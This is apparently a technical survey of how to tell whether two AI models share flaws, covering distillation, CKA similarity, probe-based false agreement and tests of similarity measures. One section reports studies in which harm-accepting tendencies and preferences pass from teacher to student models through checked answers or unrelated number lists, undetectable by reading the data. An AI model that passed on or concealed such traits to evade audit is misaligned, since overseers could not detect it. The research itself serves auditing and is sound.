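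Random picking understates how often independent models would agree, though, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Suppose a question has three wrong options, and models that get it wrong choose one of them 70% of the time and each of the others 15% of the time. Two models that err independently will then agree 53.5% of the time, compared with 33% if they picked at random. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, 2026) argues that whether models agree "too much" always depends on the choice of baseline and on which models and questions the researcher includes. Accurate models may also agree more because the questions they still get wrong are unusually misleading, or because the answer key is wrong.

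The baseline matters for finding the cause of a shared flaw, because it separates what a particular pair of models has in common from what nearly all models have in common. An auditor who only wants to know how far to trust a match doesn't have to choose a baseline, since two models can give the same plausible but wrong answer whichever baseline is used.

### The same data and the same simple cues

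If a body of text repeats an error or omits a topic, models trained on it tend to have the same error or gap. The clearest evidence comes from experiments in which researchers plant the flaw themselves, as Eshuijs and colleagues did with the actors' names. For large language models, the evidence is mostly circumstantial. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) compared four model families' errors about the features of 300 writing systems, such as which direction a script runs in. The errors were correlated across families, and the paper suggests that the cause is the web text all four learned from. But the families have other things in common, and nobody retrained them on different text to test this explanation.

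*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 over 568 yes-or-no questions. These correlations are weak evidence of a shared flaw, because each error is the forecast probability minus the outcome (1 or 0), and the outcome is the same for every model. If half the events happened, two models that independently chose every probability at random between 0 and 1 would have an error correlation of 0.75. The paper suggests overlapping data, similar training on human feedback and similar architectures as possible causes, but does not separate their effects.

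Data can make a shortcut available, and models take it partly because networks learn easy features sooner than hard ones, as Lampinen and colleagues found. Once an easy feature predicts almost every label, few errors remain to drive the learning of a harder one. Two models can therefore learn the same shortcut without sharing any training examples. Suppose two hospitals each use a portable X-ray machine for their sickest patients, and each trains its own model to detect pneumonia. Both models may learn to recognise the portable machine. An auditor who checked only for overlapping data would wrongly treat the models as independent.

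### Architecture, developer and base model

Some biases come from the type of model. *Residual-as-Teacher* (Yamamoto and Wainwright, 2026) gives several examples. Decision trees are biased towards sudden steps in one variable at a time, while methods that average over nearby examples blur sudden steps. Deep networks are biased towards patterns that vary slowly. These biases don't depend on the data, so two models of the same type can share them even if they learned from different examples.

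The effect of architecture is harder to isolate in language models. The Hugging Face leaderboard includes many fine-tuned versions of the same base models, so two models with the same architecture often also share their original weights and training data. The 7.6 points in the table may therefore be due as much to those shared weights and data as to architecture. Nearly all the models are also transformers, so comparing them can't show which errors come from the transformer design.

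Models from one developer may share data, filtering rules and feedback from the same human raters. Models built on the same base model are more closely tied, because they start with everything it learned, including its mistakes. On HELM, a Llama 3.2 model that can read images and an earlier, text-only Llama 3.1 model gave the same wrong answer on 97% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues had expected a high figure, because the Llama 3.2 model builds on a relative of the Llama 3.1 model.

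According to the component-sharing hypothesis, models with more components in common produce more similar outputs. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) points out that many tasks have a large number of equally accurate solutions that make different predictions about individual cases. Standard training often fails to produce this variety unless developers aim for it.

### When one model learns from another

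In distillation, the stronger model is the teacher and the weaker one is the student. The student usually learns to reproduce the probabilities that the teacher gives to each possible answer, by minimising

loss = sum over answers of P_teacher × log(P_teacher / P_student)

The loss is lowest when the student's probabilities match the teacher's, whether or not the teacher is right. If the teacher gives a wrong answer a probability of 90%, training pushes the student towards 90% too. Developers can also train the student on correct labels, which pushes it back towards the right answers, but only where they have labels.

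An early experiment shows what happens when the student copies the teacher's internals as well as its outputs. In *Knowledge Distillation from Internal Representations*, Aguilar, Ling and colleagues (2019) used a 12-layer version of BERT, a 2018 language model, to teach six-layer versions to decide whether two questions from the website Quora meant the same thing. One student learned only from the teacher's output probabilities. The other also learned to match the teacher's attention patterns and its summary of each input, layer by layer. The first three rows below give their results, and the last two follow from them.

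| | Learned from outputs | Also matched internals |
|---|---|---|
| Errors where the teacher was right (36,967 pairs) | 1,566 | 776 |
| Errors where the teacher was wrong (3,463 pairs) | 2,231 | 2,713 |
| Total errors | 3,797 | 3,489 |
| Error rate when student and teacher agree | 5.9% | 7.0% |
| Teacher's errors on which the student disagrees | 36% | 22% |

The student that matched the teacher's internals was more accurate than the other student but less useful as a check on the teacher. Its disagreements exposed 750 of the teacher's mistakes, compared with 1,232 for the other student. An auditor who used the teacher as the reference would have given the matching student a much better score for similarity. This is one experiment on one dataset with very old models, but the method explains the result, since the training rewarded resemblance to the teacher even where the teacher was wrong.

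Yamamoto and Wainwright proved that, for a family of regression methods in which the teacher has a fixed bias, the error of a student that copies the teacher never falls below a certain level, however many examples it sees. Suppose the teacher's method recovers only 80% of any pattern, and the true value is 10. The student learns 8 and stays there. Their alternative uses the teacher's method to estimate the student's remaining error from labelled data. The method recovers 80% of the missing 2, or 1.6, which takes the student to 9.6, and the next round takes it to 9.92. This wouldn't work if the method missed the pattern completely, because it would then estimate the remaining error as zero.

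### What students keep and what they lose

A student model can copy its teacher's mistakes without inheriting its strengths. Cheng, Agarwal and Amiri (2025), in *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?*, trained text and image classifiers, both in the standard way and with eight methods meant to reduce reliance on shortcuts, then distilled them into smaller student models. They measured how much less accurate each model was on examples where the shortcut fails than on ordinary test examples. This gap was usually larger for students than for their teachers, and a bigger teacher didn't reliably narrow it. In one comparison, the smallest student's gap was 6.5 points with a medium-sized teacher and 8.1 points with a larger one.

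However, distilled students did about as well on the difficult examples as small models trained without a teacher. They did better on ordinary examples, which widened the gap in performance between the two kinds of example. So the teacher mostly improved performance where the shortcut works.

Cheng and colleagues also compared teachers and students with CKA. The student's early, middle and late layers resembled the teacher's corresponding layers on ordinary examples, but the resemblance weakened in the middle and late layers on difficult ones. An auditor who computed CKA only on ordinary data might wrongly conclude that the student had inherited the teacher's resistance to shortcuts.

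Better data was the most effective remedy. Training on text filtered to remove shortcuts, or on images with balanced groups, cut the average difference between the teachers' and students' drops from 12.7 to 8.2 points. Distilling in several small steps cut it to 9.9, and starting the student from the teacher's weights cut it to 11.5.

*Distilled Circuits* (Haskins and Adams, 2025) examines how a student reorganises its teacher's circuits. It compares GPT-2 with its student DistilGPT2, which has half as many layers, on continuing a number sequence embedded in text. Both models had three important kinds of attention head: some detect the numbers, some move them to the end of the text, and some help work out the next one. DistilGPT2 had no counterpart to another of the teacher's heads, which detects repeated elements. It also merged the work of two other teacher components into one and dropped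 a component that pushed the teacher towards a wrong answer.

The student relied much more heavily than the teacher on the heads it kept. Removing the number-detecting head reduced the student's preference for the right answer by 88%, compared with 33% for the teacher. Haskins and Adams also found this heavier reliance in students of BERT and of Llama 3.1 8B. They attribute it to the students' smaller size, so small models trained without a teacher might show it too. Still, two models whose heads do the same jobs can respond very differently to damage because only one has backups.

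### Traits that pass through correct answers

A student can inherit a teacher's other tendencies even when the teacher's answers have been checked. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) made two versions of Qwen3-32B, one more willing to accept a risk of harm to people and one less willing. Both versions answered the same science and reasoning questions. The researchers kept only correct answers, none of which involved harmful requests, and used them to train smaller models with different base models.

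They then tested the students on scenarios in which a business goal conflicts with a risk to people. A student based on IBM's Granite 4.1 8B chose the safer option 28% of the time after learning from the harm-accepting teacher, 45% after learning from the unmodified teacher and 52% after learning from the harm-avoiding one. For a student based on Qwen2.5 7B, the figures were 31%, 46% and 59%.

Much of the effect came from the roughly 2% of positions where the two teachers would have chosen different next tokens, often ordinary words such as "how" and "rather". When Tang and Yen left those positions out of the training, the difference between the two students shrank from 23 to 10 points for Granite and from 28 to 20 for Qwen. Leaving out the same number of random positions didn't shrink the differences. The effect also remained after another model rewrote the answers and after later safety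 training.

The effect was weaker when the teachers were versions of a Mistral model, and the Granite student hardly changed. The teachers' attitudes also had no consistent effect on whether students complied with harmful requests. So a student doesn't inherit all of its teacher's traits, but nobody could have identified the ones it did inherit by reading the answers.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

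In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported a stranger case, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. Researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats, for example, and have it continue lists of random numbers. They discard any output that contains anything but numbers and train a student model on the rest. The student then names cats as its favourite animal more often.

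According to *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026), Cloud and colleagues attributed the transfer of traits from teacher to student to shared starting weights. If both models start from the same weights, then under certain conditions a small training step towards the teacher's outputs, on any data, also moves the student's weights towards the teacher's, and the student can pick up the teacher's other traits as a result. Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models that started from different weights. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) suggests that both models need the same internal links between a preference and its side effects on the numbers the teacher generates, and that only models with the same starting point would have them.

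Later results suggest that shared weights help but aren't essential. Tang and colleagues tested versions of Pythia all trained on the same text. They counted a transfer as clear when a student preferred the animal more strongly than every control student did.

| What teacher and student had in common | Runs with clear transfer | Median increase in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (the same model) | 97% | 35.3 points |
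| Starting weights, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Data order, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

In OLMo, another model family, transfer was again strongest within the same model, but models that shared only their starting weights showed no more transfer than models that shared neither starting weights nor training text. Part of the signal was how often each number appeared. Random lists with the teacher's number frequencies still produced 40–92% of the transfer in Pythia and 5–36% in OLMo.

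The effect can be fragile. Nief and colleagues trained a student on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves, keeping the model's standard opening instructions in place. At the best setting, the student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers with those instructions present but in only 13% without them, close to the 9% before training. The effect also vanished when they trained all the model's weights instead of a small add-on. But Tang and colleagues found transfer in Pythia with all the weights trained, so the add-on isn't necessary.

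Useful skills can pass the same way. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a student reached 59.8% accuracy at counting letters, a gain of 32.5 points, after training on a skilled teacher's answers to unrelated instructions. A student with a different base model gained almost nothing. The target would therefore resemble its teacher whether the target was right or wrong, so inheritance doesn't show that the target is wrong.

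### What to ask about a pair of models

| Subject | Question | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Did both learn from the same sources or the same labels? | Both may repeat the same errors or lack the same information |
| Lineage | Do they have the same base model or starting weights? | One set of mistakes may have passed to both |
| Objective | Did training reward the same thing, such as approval from similar human raters? | Both may have learned to satisfy the raters instead of being right |
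| Teacher | Did either learn from the other's outputs, or both from a third model's? | Training may have produced the match directly |

Outsiders often can't find out how two models are related. On HELM, Google's Text Unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between them. OpenAI has alleged, as Yamamoto and Wainwright mention, that DeepSeek used ChatGPT as a teacher. Even open documentation can be wrong. Tang and colleagues discovered that a set of Pythia models released as having different starting weights had the same ones, so they had to train new models for their experiment. Developers may not know the full answer either, because text collected from the web can include other models' outputs.

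A model's outputs can provide clues about its history when that history is secret. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) collected answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how much better two models' answers compressed together than apart. They then removed the part of the result predictable from the answers' length and characters. Pairs with less in common on this measure gave the same wrong answer less often on all ten benchmarks, even after allowing for accuracy and similarity of meaning. The average correlation was modest, at −0.22.

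An auditor can use a measure like this to flag a suspicious pair of models, but it can't show whether the cause is shared training data, a common ancestor or a common teacher. A reassuring score doesn't rule out a shared flaw, since two models can write very differently and still have learned the same false claim from the same source.

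## Does comparing internals reveal errors that both models make?

Two models' internals can be as similar when both models are wrong as when both are right, so a similarity score does little to reveal shared errors. A better approach is to read a verdict on each claim from each model's activations and look for disagreements. This misses fewer shared errors than comparing the models' answers, but only because the verdicts are more accurate than the answers. Errors in the verdicts are at least as correlated between the two models as errors in the answers.

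### Similarity on hard and easy problems

In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) tested whether language models' internals are more alike on problems the models solve. They gave 14 models 800 problems, 200 each from benchmarks of maths, science, common misconceptions and common sense. They recorded each model's activations at the last token of the question, before the model began its answer. They classed the 201 problems that at most four models solved as hard, and the 224 that at least ten solved as easy.

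Averaged over all 91 pairs of models, CKA was 0.897 on the hard problems and 0.830 on the easy ones. When Usama and Chang added two models with 70 and 72 billion parameters, the scores were 0.901 and 0.839. The result varied by subject, however:

| Benchmark | CKA on hard problems minus CKA on easy ones |
|---|---|
| Science (ARC-Challenge) | +0.110 |
| Misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | +0.084 |
| Common sense (HellaSwag) | +0.007 |
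| Maths (GSM8K) | −0.122 |

Usama and Chang suggest that maths is different because there are few correct ways to do arithmetic, so successful models have to work alike. They acknowledge that they thought of this explanation after seeing the result. The explanation also fits poorly with activations recorded before the models had written any working.

The four differences average 0.02, much less than the overall difference of 0.067. Part of the overall difference may therefore come from the mix of benchmarks in each group. Almost all models represent maths problems differently from science questions, so a group with a more varied mix will have a higher CKA for that reason alone.

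For the other subjects, Usama and Chang propose that hard problems make a model's attention spread more evenly over the question, which limits how much models can differ. In six models, attention was more spread out on problems that fewer models solved, with correlations of 0.41 to 0.48 in magnitude. But attention can also spread further over a longer question, so question length might explain these correlations.

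### Could chance explain the difference?

Usama and Chang used linear CKA without correcting for chance, although each group has only about 200 problems and the activations have thousands of dimensions. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024) cites an approximate formula for the CKA score that pure noise would get. If both models have 2,000 dimensions, the formula gives 0.908 for 201 problems and 0.899 for 224.

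Noise alone could therefore produce scores as high as those observed, although the chance level for real activations is usually lower. But the unequal sizes of the two groups would explain a difference of only about 0.01.

A second experiment makes group size an even less likely explanation. Usama and Chang tested four base models on 173 problems that none of them solved and 100 that all of them solved. Chance favours the smaller group, which here is the easy one (0.95 against 0.92 for noise with 2,000 dimensions). Yet CKA was 0.962 on the hard problems and 0.827 on the easy ones. (The paper gives the difference as 0.117, but these two figures differ by 0.135.)

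Group size matters more in some of the paper's other comparisons. On the five problems that all 14 models solved, CKA was 0.912, but noise would give a CKA over 0.99 with so few inputs. Usama and Chang also found a higher CKA on problems where two models gave different answers (0.951) than where they gave the same answer (0.906). The sizes of these two sets varied between model pairs. With 2,000 dimensions, noise would give a CKA of 0.87 on 300 problems and 0.80 on 500, so a difference in size could easily produce a gap this large.

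The chance level could still be higher on hard problems if activations vary along more independent directions on them than on easy ones. Suppose the activations varied equally along 200 directions on the 201 hard problems and along 150 on the 224 easy ones. Two unrelated models would then have a CKA of about 0.50 on the hard problems and 0.40 on the easy ones. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) reports a related effect, in which adding random noise to a language model's activations raised uncorrected CKA. If hard problems produce noisier activations, CKA could be higher on them even if the models have no more in common there.

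Shuffling the inputs separately within each group would test this. Gröger and colleagues caution that a shuffle must preserve any clusters in the data, so here it should swap problems only within the same benchmark.

### What the nearest-neighbour check adds

Usama and Chang repeated the comparison using mutual nearest neighbours, a measure whose chance level depends only on the number of neighbours and inputs. They also compared untrained copies of the 14 models, with random weights.

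| | CKA | Neighbour overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Hard problems | 0.897 | 0.645 |
| Easy problems | 0.830 | 0.584 |
| All 800 problems, trained models | 0.612 | 0.435 |
| All 800 problems, untrained models | 0.864 | 0.592 |

The paper gives the number of neighbours as five in one place and ten in another, but either way chance would produce an overlap of no more than 0.05 in the hard and easy groups. The measured overlaps are far above that, and the overlap is still higher for the hard problems. This is the best evidence that the difference between the groups is not just an artefact of uncorrected CKA.

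However, the check doesn't show that the models reason alike on hard problems. Untrained models can't reason, yet they were more similar than trained ones on both measures. Similar questions tend to produce similar activations even in a random network, as Cui and colleagues found with images. Usama and Chang conclude that models start out similar and become less so with training, and that much of the remaining similarity comes from their architecture and inputs.

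The scores for all 800 problems can't be compared directly with those for the two smaller groups, because both measures tend to fall as the number of inputs grows.

It is therefore plausible that models are *more* alike when they fail on science questions and common misconceptions, but this is not established in general. Even if there is no true difference, an auditor has a problem, because wrong targets would match the reference as closely as right ones. Among these benchmarks, only maths shows the pattern an auditor needs, in which right targets match the reference more closely than wrong ones.

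CKA does predict some behaviour. In *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction*, Potter, Eisape and colleagues (2026) had 23 language models play games in every pairing, including each model with itself. In one game, a model gave a one-word hint and its partner had to guess the secret word. The most similar pairs made about 66% more correct guesses than the least similar ones, and the results were consistent with and without the correction for chance. The link was strongest for similarity in the early layers, which Potter and colleagues think may reflect a shared understanding of words. But two models can coordinate well because they make the same associations, whether or not those associations are correct.

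### Similar questions, different answers?

Usama and Chang also split each model's layers at the point where a probe could first predict, better than chance, whether the model would answer correctly. CKA averaged 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. They conclude that models encode questions similarly but produce answers differently.

This point may not be where a model settles on its answer, because a probe could predict failure just by detecting that a question is difficult. *The Shape of Wisdom* (Rana, 2026) tracked the answers themselves in four open models and found that the answer to a factual question became readable within a single layer, between 47% and 71% of the way through the network. Usama and Chang also report a CKA of 0.917 in the models' "deep layers", which is hard to reconcile with the figure of 0.274.

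When they applied the probes for correctness to other models, a probe trained on one model was right 66% of the time about whether another would answer correctly. Always predicting each model's more common result would be right 62.9% of the time, so the probes added only about 3 points. That gain may not reflect a shared representation of correctness. Models score lower on some benchmarks than others, so a probe can gain accuracy by detecting which benchmark a question comes from.

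*Same Benchmark, Same Subspace* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives a reason to take this possibility seriously. Kim and Lee identified the directions that best separated correct from incorrect answers in 50 models. Within one benchmark, these directions were closely aligned even between unrelated models, with a similarity of up to 0.87, compared with about 0.001 for random directions. Directions from different benchmarks were barely aligned.

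Usama and Chang then removed the directions that predicted correctness, and only 1.5% of answers changed. This first test used the five problems that all 14 models had solved, so 1.5% is about one of at most 70 answers. In a larger test with eight models and 60 to 100 problems each, 5.5% of answers changed. They conclude that models share information about correctness but that this information has little effect on their answers.

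The second part of that conclusion is reasonable, but it doesn't mean that the models' shared representations have little effect on their answers. Information about whether an answer will be correct is different from information about what the answer is, so a model can lose the first and still give the same answer. Changing the information about the answer itself had a large effect. For questions that a model had answered wrongly, Rana moved its activations to the average position for the right answer. Late in the network, this made the model answer correctly in 83–97% of cases, compared with 2–4% for random moves of the same size.

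### How often two models accept the same false claim

CKA gives one score for a whole set of inputs, so it can't show which answers are wrong. To find individual errors, researchers need each model's judgment on each item. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) uses a second model to check the first without an answer key. If the second model disagrees with an answer, the answer is more likely to be wrong. But this method misses an error when both models make it.

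Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) studied these missed errors in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*. They call it "false agreement" when two readers both accept the same false claim. A reader can be a model's own yes-or-no answer or a probe on its activations.

Consider only false claims. Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of them that the two readers wrongly accept, and let FA be the share that both accept. If the errors were independent, FA would be p₁ × p₂. The covariance of the errors is the amount by which FA exceeds this:

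covariance = FA − p₁p₂

The correlation between the errors, ρ, is the covariance divided by the two standard deviations. An event that happens with probability p has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)), so

ρ = (FA − p₁p₂) / [√(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))]

Rearranging gives

FA = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term depends only on the readers' error rates. The second is the extra overlap from error correlation, the tendency of two readers to make mistakes on the same items.

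Suppose one reader accepts 10% of false claims and the other accepts 5%. If their errors are independent, the overlap is 0.5% of false claims. The overlap can be at most 5%, which happens when the first reader accepts every false claim that the second does. Two pairs of readers with the same error rates can therefore differ tenfold in how many errors they share.

| Error correlation | False claims both accept | Better reader's errors exposed by disagreement |
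|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 90% |
| 0.3 | 2.5% | 51% |
| 0.69 (the maximum here) | 5% | 0% |

Gorbett and colleagues measured these quantities in 15 open-weight models from five families, with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters. The models judged fixed statements from five datasets rather than each other's writing, where their errors may be more correlated. Six of the models can reason before answering, but the researchers turned this off. The results may not apply when reasoning is on, or to the strongest closed models.

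On average, disagreement between two probes exposed only about 40% of the more accurate probe's errors, because the other probe made the rest of those errors too.

### Finding shared errors without an answer key

Measuring false agreement normally requires knowing which claims are false. Gorbett and colleagues found a way to establish a minimum without this knowledge. They pair each claim with a complement, so that exactly one of the two is true:

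- Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two.
- Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two.

A reader that accepts both claims must be wrong about one of them, and we can tell this without doing the arithmetic. If two readers both accept both claims, they have accepted the same false claim. The share of pairs where this happens is the consistency floor, the lowest possible rate of false agreement.

Suppose two readers judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in ten of them. In six of those ten, both also accept the true claim, and in the other four, at least one rejects it. False agreement is 10%, and the floor is 6%.

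If both readers do this, the floor can't detect their error, because their verdicts are consistent with each other and with themselves, just as they would be if both were right. Gorbett and colleagues prove that every method has this limit without labels or further assumptions, since swapping which claim is true turns a shared correct verdict into a shared error without changing anything we can observe. The only guaranteed maximum for shared errors is the share of pairs in which both readers accept the same claim, which is usually far too high to be useful.

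The floor worked best for readers with an obvious flaw. When models answered yes or no in the ordinary way, it accounted for 71–98% of false agreement, depending on the dataset. But many models tended to say yes to almost anything, including both claims in a pair. Correcting for this by requiring more confidence for a yes lowered the figure to 30–78%.

For probes, the floor accounted for 5% to 77% of false agreement. The lowest figure came from BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, with probes trained on both claims in each pair. This training teaches a probe to give the two claims opposite labels, so when it mislabels one, it tends to mislabel the other too. In 73% of false agreements on BoolQ, both probes labeled the false claim true and the true claim false. When the researchers trained the probes on only one claim from each pair, the floor's share rose from 5% to 20%.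 A reader trained to be consistent can therefore look much safer on this test than it is.

The guarantee also depends on the two claims in each pair being logical opposites. If both claims are true, two readers can accept both without making any mistake. Gorbett and colleagues built their pairs from existing datasets, and only one of the four they used for this test contained logical opposites. An auditor would have to write new pairs for the claims in question.

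### More accurate, but not more independent

Gorbett and colleagues also tested whether two kinds of linear probe, a mean-difference probe and a standard logistic classifier, share fewer errors than the models' answers do. Answering yes more often means accepting more false claims, so they adjusted each model's answers to match the probe's rate of yes answers.

| Source of false agreement | Answers | Mean-difference probes | Answers | Logistic probes |
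|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rates alone | 9.3% | 5.4% | 10.5% | 4.6% |
| Error correlation | 4.0% | 3.7% | 4.0% | 4.2% |
| **Total** | **13.3%** | **9.1%** | **14.5%** | **8.8%** |

(The two columns for answers differ because the two kinds of probe say yes at different rates.)

Mean-difference probes reduced false agreement from 13.3% to 9.1%, almost entirely because of lower error rates. The correlation between the two models' errors was 0.25 for answers and 0.28 for mean-difference probes, and the logistic probes' errors were clearly more correlated than those of the matching answers, so looking inside the models did not make their errors more independent.

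The comparison gives the probes an advantage because they were trained on labelled examples, whereas the models answered without that training. The improvement also varied by dataset. Mean-difference probes cut false agreement from 21.0% to 10.2% on TruthfulQA but did slightly worse than the models' answers on BoolQ.

Two probes trained on the same examples might also pick up the same accidental patterns, which would make their errors more correlated. When Gorbett and colleagues trained the probes on separate halves of the data, the correlation fell by 0.04 for logistic probes and hardly changed for mean-difference probes, while false agreement stayed the same.

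### Why different model families help so little

One way to try to reduce shared errors is to pair models from different families. This lowered the correlation between probe errors from 0.36 to 0.26 for mean-difference probes and from 0.42 to 0.35 for logistic probes. But false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9% for mean-difference probes, and it rose from 8.4% to 8.9% for logistic probes.

The rise occurred because two of the five families had only one model each, and those models were less accurate than average. They could appear only in pairs from different families, which raised the error rate of that group. Among the three families with more than one model, false agreement for logistic probes was 8.4% both within and across families.

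Even a real drop in correlation has little effect on false agreement, because the formula multiplies ρ by a small number. Mean-difference probes in those three families wrongly accepted about 21% of false claims, and for two readers with that error rate, the multiplier is 0.21 × 0.79, or about 0.17. Pairing across families lowered ρ by about 0.07, which reduces false agreement by only about 1 percentage point. False agreement ranged from 0.5% to 29% across all pairs and datasets, so family had a very small effect compared with the other differences between pairs.

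Low correlation between readers' errors can be a bad sign if it comes from the readers being inaccurate. On a set of simple factual statements, the pair with the least correlated errors had a false-agreement rate of 4.9%, compared with 0.6% for the best pair.

### Do shared errors leave a trace?

If two models' internals looked different when both were wrong, a classifier with access to both might find the shared errors. Gorbett and colleagues trained such a classifier on claims that both probes had accepted, using labels that marked which were false. The table gives its AUROC for mean-difference probes, along with the scores of some simpler alternatives. An AUROC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

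| Method of ranking the accepted claims | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Detector trained on both models' activations | 0.82 |
| Same detector trained on the better single model | 0.84 |
| Logistic truth probes on the two models | 0.90 |
| Detector trained on other datasets | 0.64 |
| Confidence of the less certain probe | 0.71 |

The detector found many shared errors, but adding the second model's activations did not help. Each model's activations contained signs of its own errors, and reading the two together revealed no additional pattern. This is the most direct evidence that detecting shared errors doesn't depend on comparing the models' internals.

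The best method for finding errors shared by the two models' mean-difference probes was to use logistic truth probes, which were more accurate. These were trained only to separate true claims from false ones, with no information about where the two models agreed, but they found the shared errors better than the detector built for that purpose.

A more accurate reader also makes fewer errors, and those that remain are harder to detect. When the logistic probes were the readers, the detector scored only 0.73 on the claims both probes accepted. Ranking the claims by the less certain probe's confidence scored slightly higher, at 0.77, and required no labels beyond those used to train the probes. With mean-difference probes, an auditor who used this ranking to review the least certain 10% of accepted claims would find about 23% of them false, compared with 10% in a random sample.

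The detector's advantage depended on having labels from the same dataset, which an auditor usually lacks. When trained on the other datasets, it did worse than chance in 67 of 428 tests with mean-difference probes. In the worst case, its AUROC was 0.11, so it usually ranked true claims as more suspicious than false ones.

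## Which tests tell shared understanding from a shared flaw?

A test can separate shared understanding from a shared flaw only if the two would produce different results. Suppose a reference and a target both classify film reviews by an actor's name planted in the text. On reviews where the name always matches the sentiment, their answers, activations and attributions can agree as closely as those of two models that use the rest of the text. The auditor has to add something that comes from neither model, such as reviews where the name and the rest of the text point to different answers, or a third model with a known flaw. Pairs of opposite claims also expose some shared errors, because the auditor knows that exactly one claim in each pair is true. By this standard, the best tests include deliberately flawed models, and the worst treat the reference as correct.

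### Trying the measures on known cases

Before relying on a similarity measure, we can test it on models whose differences we already know. In *ReSi*, Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2025) ran six such tests on 24 measures, using 14 network architectures and seven datasets. In two tests, a good measure should give lower scores to pairs of models whose accuracy or predictions differ more. In the other four, the researchers decided in advance which pairs should be more alike.

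One of those four concerns shortcuts. The researchers added an artificial feature to the training data that could reveal the label. The feature always matched the label for one group of five models, was random for another, and matched in a fixed share of examples for the other groups. The researchers compared the models on test data where the feature was random, and checked whether pairs from the same group scored higher than pairs from different groups. A perfect measure scores 1. With four groups of five models, random rankings would score about 0.21. The table shows results for one architecture and dataset in each domain.

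| Measure | Graphs | Language | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 1.00 | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| RSA | 1.00 | 0.47 | 1.00 |
| Orthogonal Procrustes | 1.00 | 0.43 | 1.00 |
| Nearest-neighbour overlap | 0.83 | 0.64 | 1.00 |

The language example used BERT on sentences from film reviews, and no measure scored above 0.64. CKA ranked best overall for language but did poorly on this test. An auditor therefore needs to know how well a measure does on shortcuts rather than on average.

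Even a measure with a perfect score rates two models as similar if both learned the shortcut, because they belong to the same group. The measure can therefore expose a target's shortcut only if the reference model didn't learn it. Klabunde and colleagues point out that they can't fully control what a model learns, and they compared only the last layers.

Fitting a flexible map before the comparison makes it harder to identify the right model. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, showed this with 20 image models and 4.5 million human judgments about which of three pictures was the odd one out. They fitted a linear map to each model's activations to predict the judgments. Then they used each fitted model in turn to generate artificial judgments, with as much random variation as people show, and refitted all 20 models to each artificial set. The model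 that generated a set should have predicted it best.

With 100,000 artificial judgments, the comparison identified the model that had generated them less than half the time. With 4.2 million, it was right less than 80% of the time (guessing would give 5%). Giving every model the same number of features didn't help. The mistakes were systematic, and a version of CLIP often scored best on data that other models had generated. Less flexible maps made the right model easier to identify but predicted the human judgments less well. *Measuring the Measures* (2025) similarly found that stricter measures separate families of models better, although it assumes that models from one family should be more alike.

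Avitan and Golan suggest choosing images that the candidate models disagree on. Real comparisons are harder than their simulation, because the right model may not be among the candidates.

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, try to test directly whether two models use the same algorithm, without working out what it is. They make variants of each model by altering components that don't affect the task. If a model is no closer to its own variants than to the other model, the two probably use the same algorithm, and the score is near 1. To calibrate the score, they wrote six algorithms for checking whether a list of ten numbers contains each of 1 to 10 exactly once, and built 100 models for each. Scores averaged 0.43 among the four algorithms that sort the list, but 0.01 between those four and the two that count. On the task of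 completing a sentence with the right name, scores averaged 0.13 between GPT-2 and Pythia models, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families.

All six algorithms were correct, so the calibration shows that the method can tell different algorithms apart, but not that it can tell correct algorithms from faulty ones. Two models with the same faulty algorithm should also score near 1.

### Inputs that the reference represents identically

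The shared-invariance test of Nanda and colleagues, from 2022, uses the same kind of synthetic images as invariance-aware stitching. These start as random pixels and are adjusted until the reference represents them almost exactly as it represents ordinary images. The target then processes both the ordinary and the synthetic images, and the score is the CKA between its two sets of activations. If the score is high, the target also ignores the differences that the reference ignores. The table compares pairs of image classifiers, some of which were trained to resist tiny malicious changes to an image (adversarial training). The last column has two scores because either model can serve as the reference.

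| Pair | Ordinary CKA | Shared invariance |
|---|---|---|
| Both with ordinary training | 0.97 | 0.61 and 0.56 |
| Both with adversarial training | 0.94 | 0.93 and 0.94 |
| One of each | 0.54 | 0.41 and 0.51 |

Nanda and colleagues also ran a worst-case version, which looks for images that leave the reference's activations unchanged but change the target's as much as possible. All the pairs scored below 0.10, so this version couldn't distinguish pairs that share most invariances from pairs that share few.

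The four-input example shows why the direction matters. The reference encodes (3a, b), and the target encodes only a. Two inputs with the same reference encoding have the same a and b, so they also have the same target encoding, and the target gets a perfect score. To detect that the target lacks b, the auditor has to choose inputs with the same target encoding and run them through the reference. Even then, if b varies at random between the two sets, the CKA is 81/82, or about 0.99, because b accounts for so little of the reference's variance. Half of the reference's answers would change, however, which would reveal the problem.

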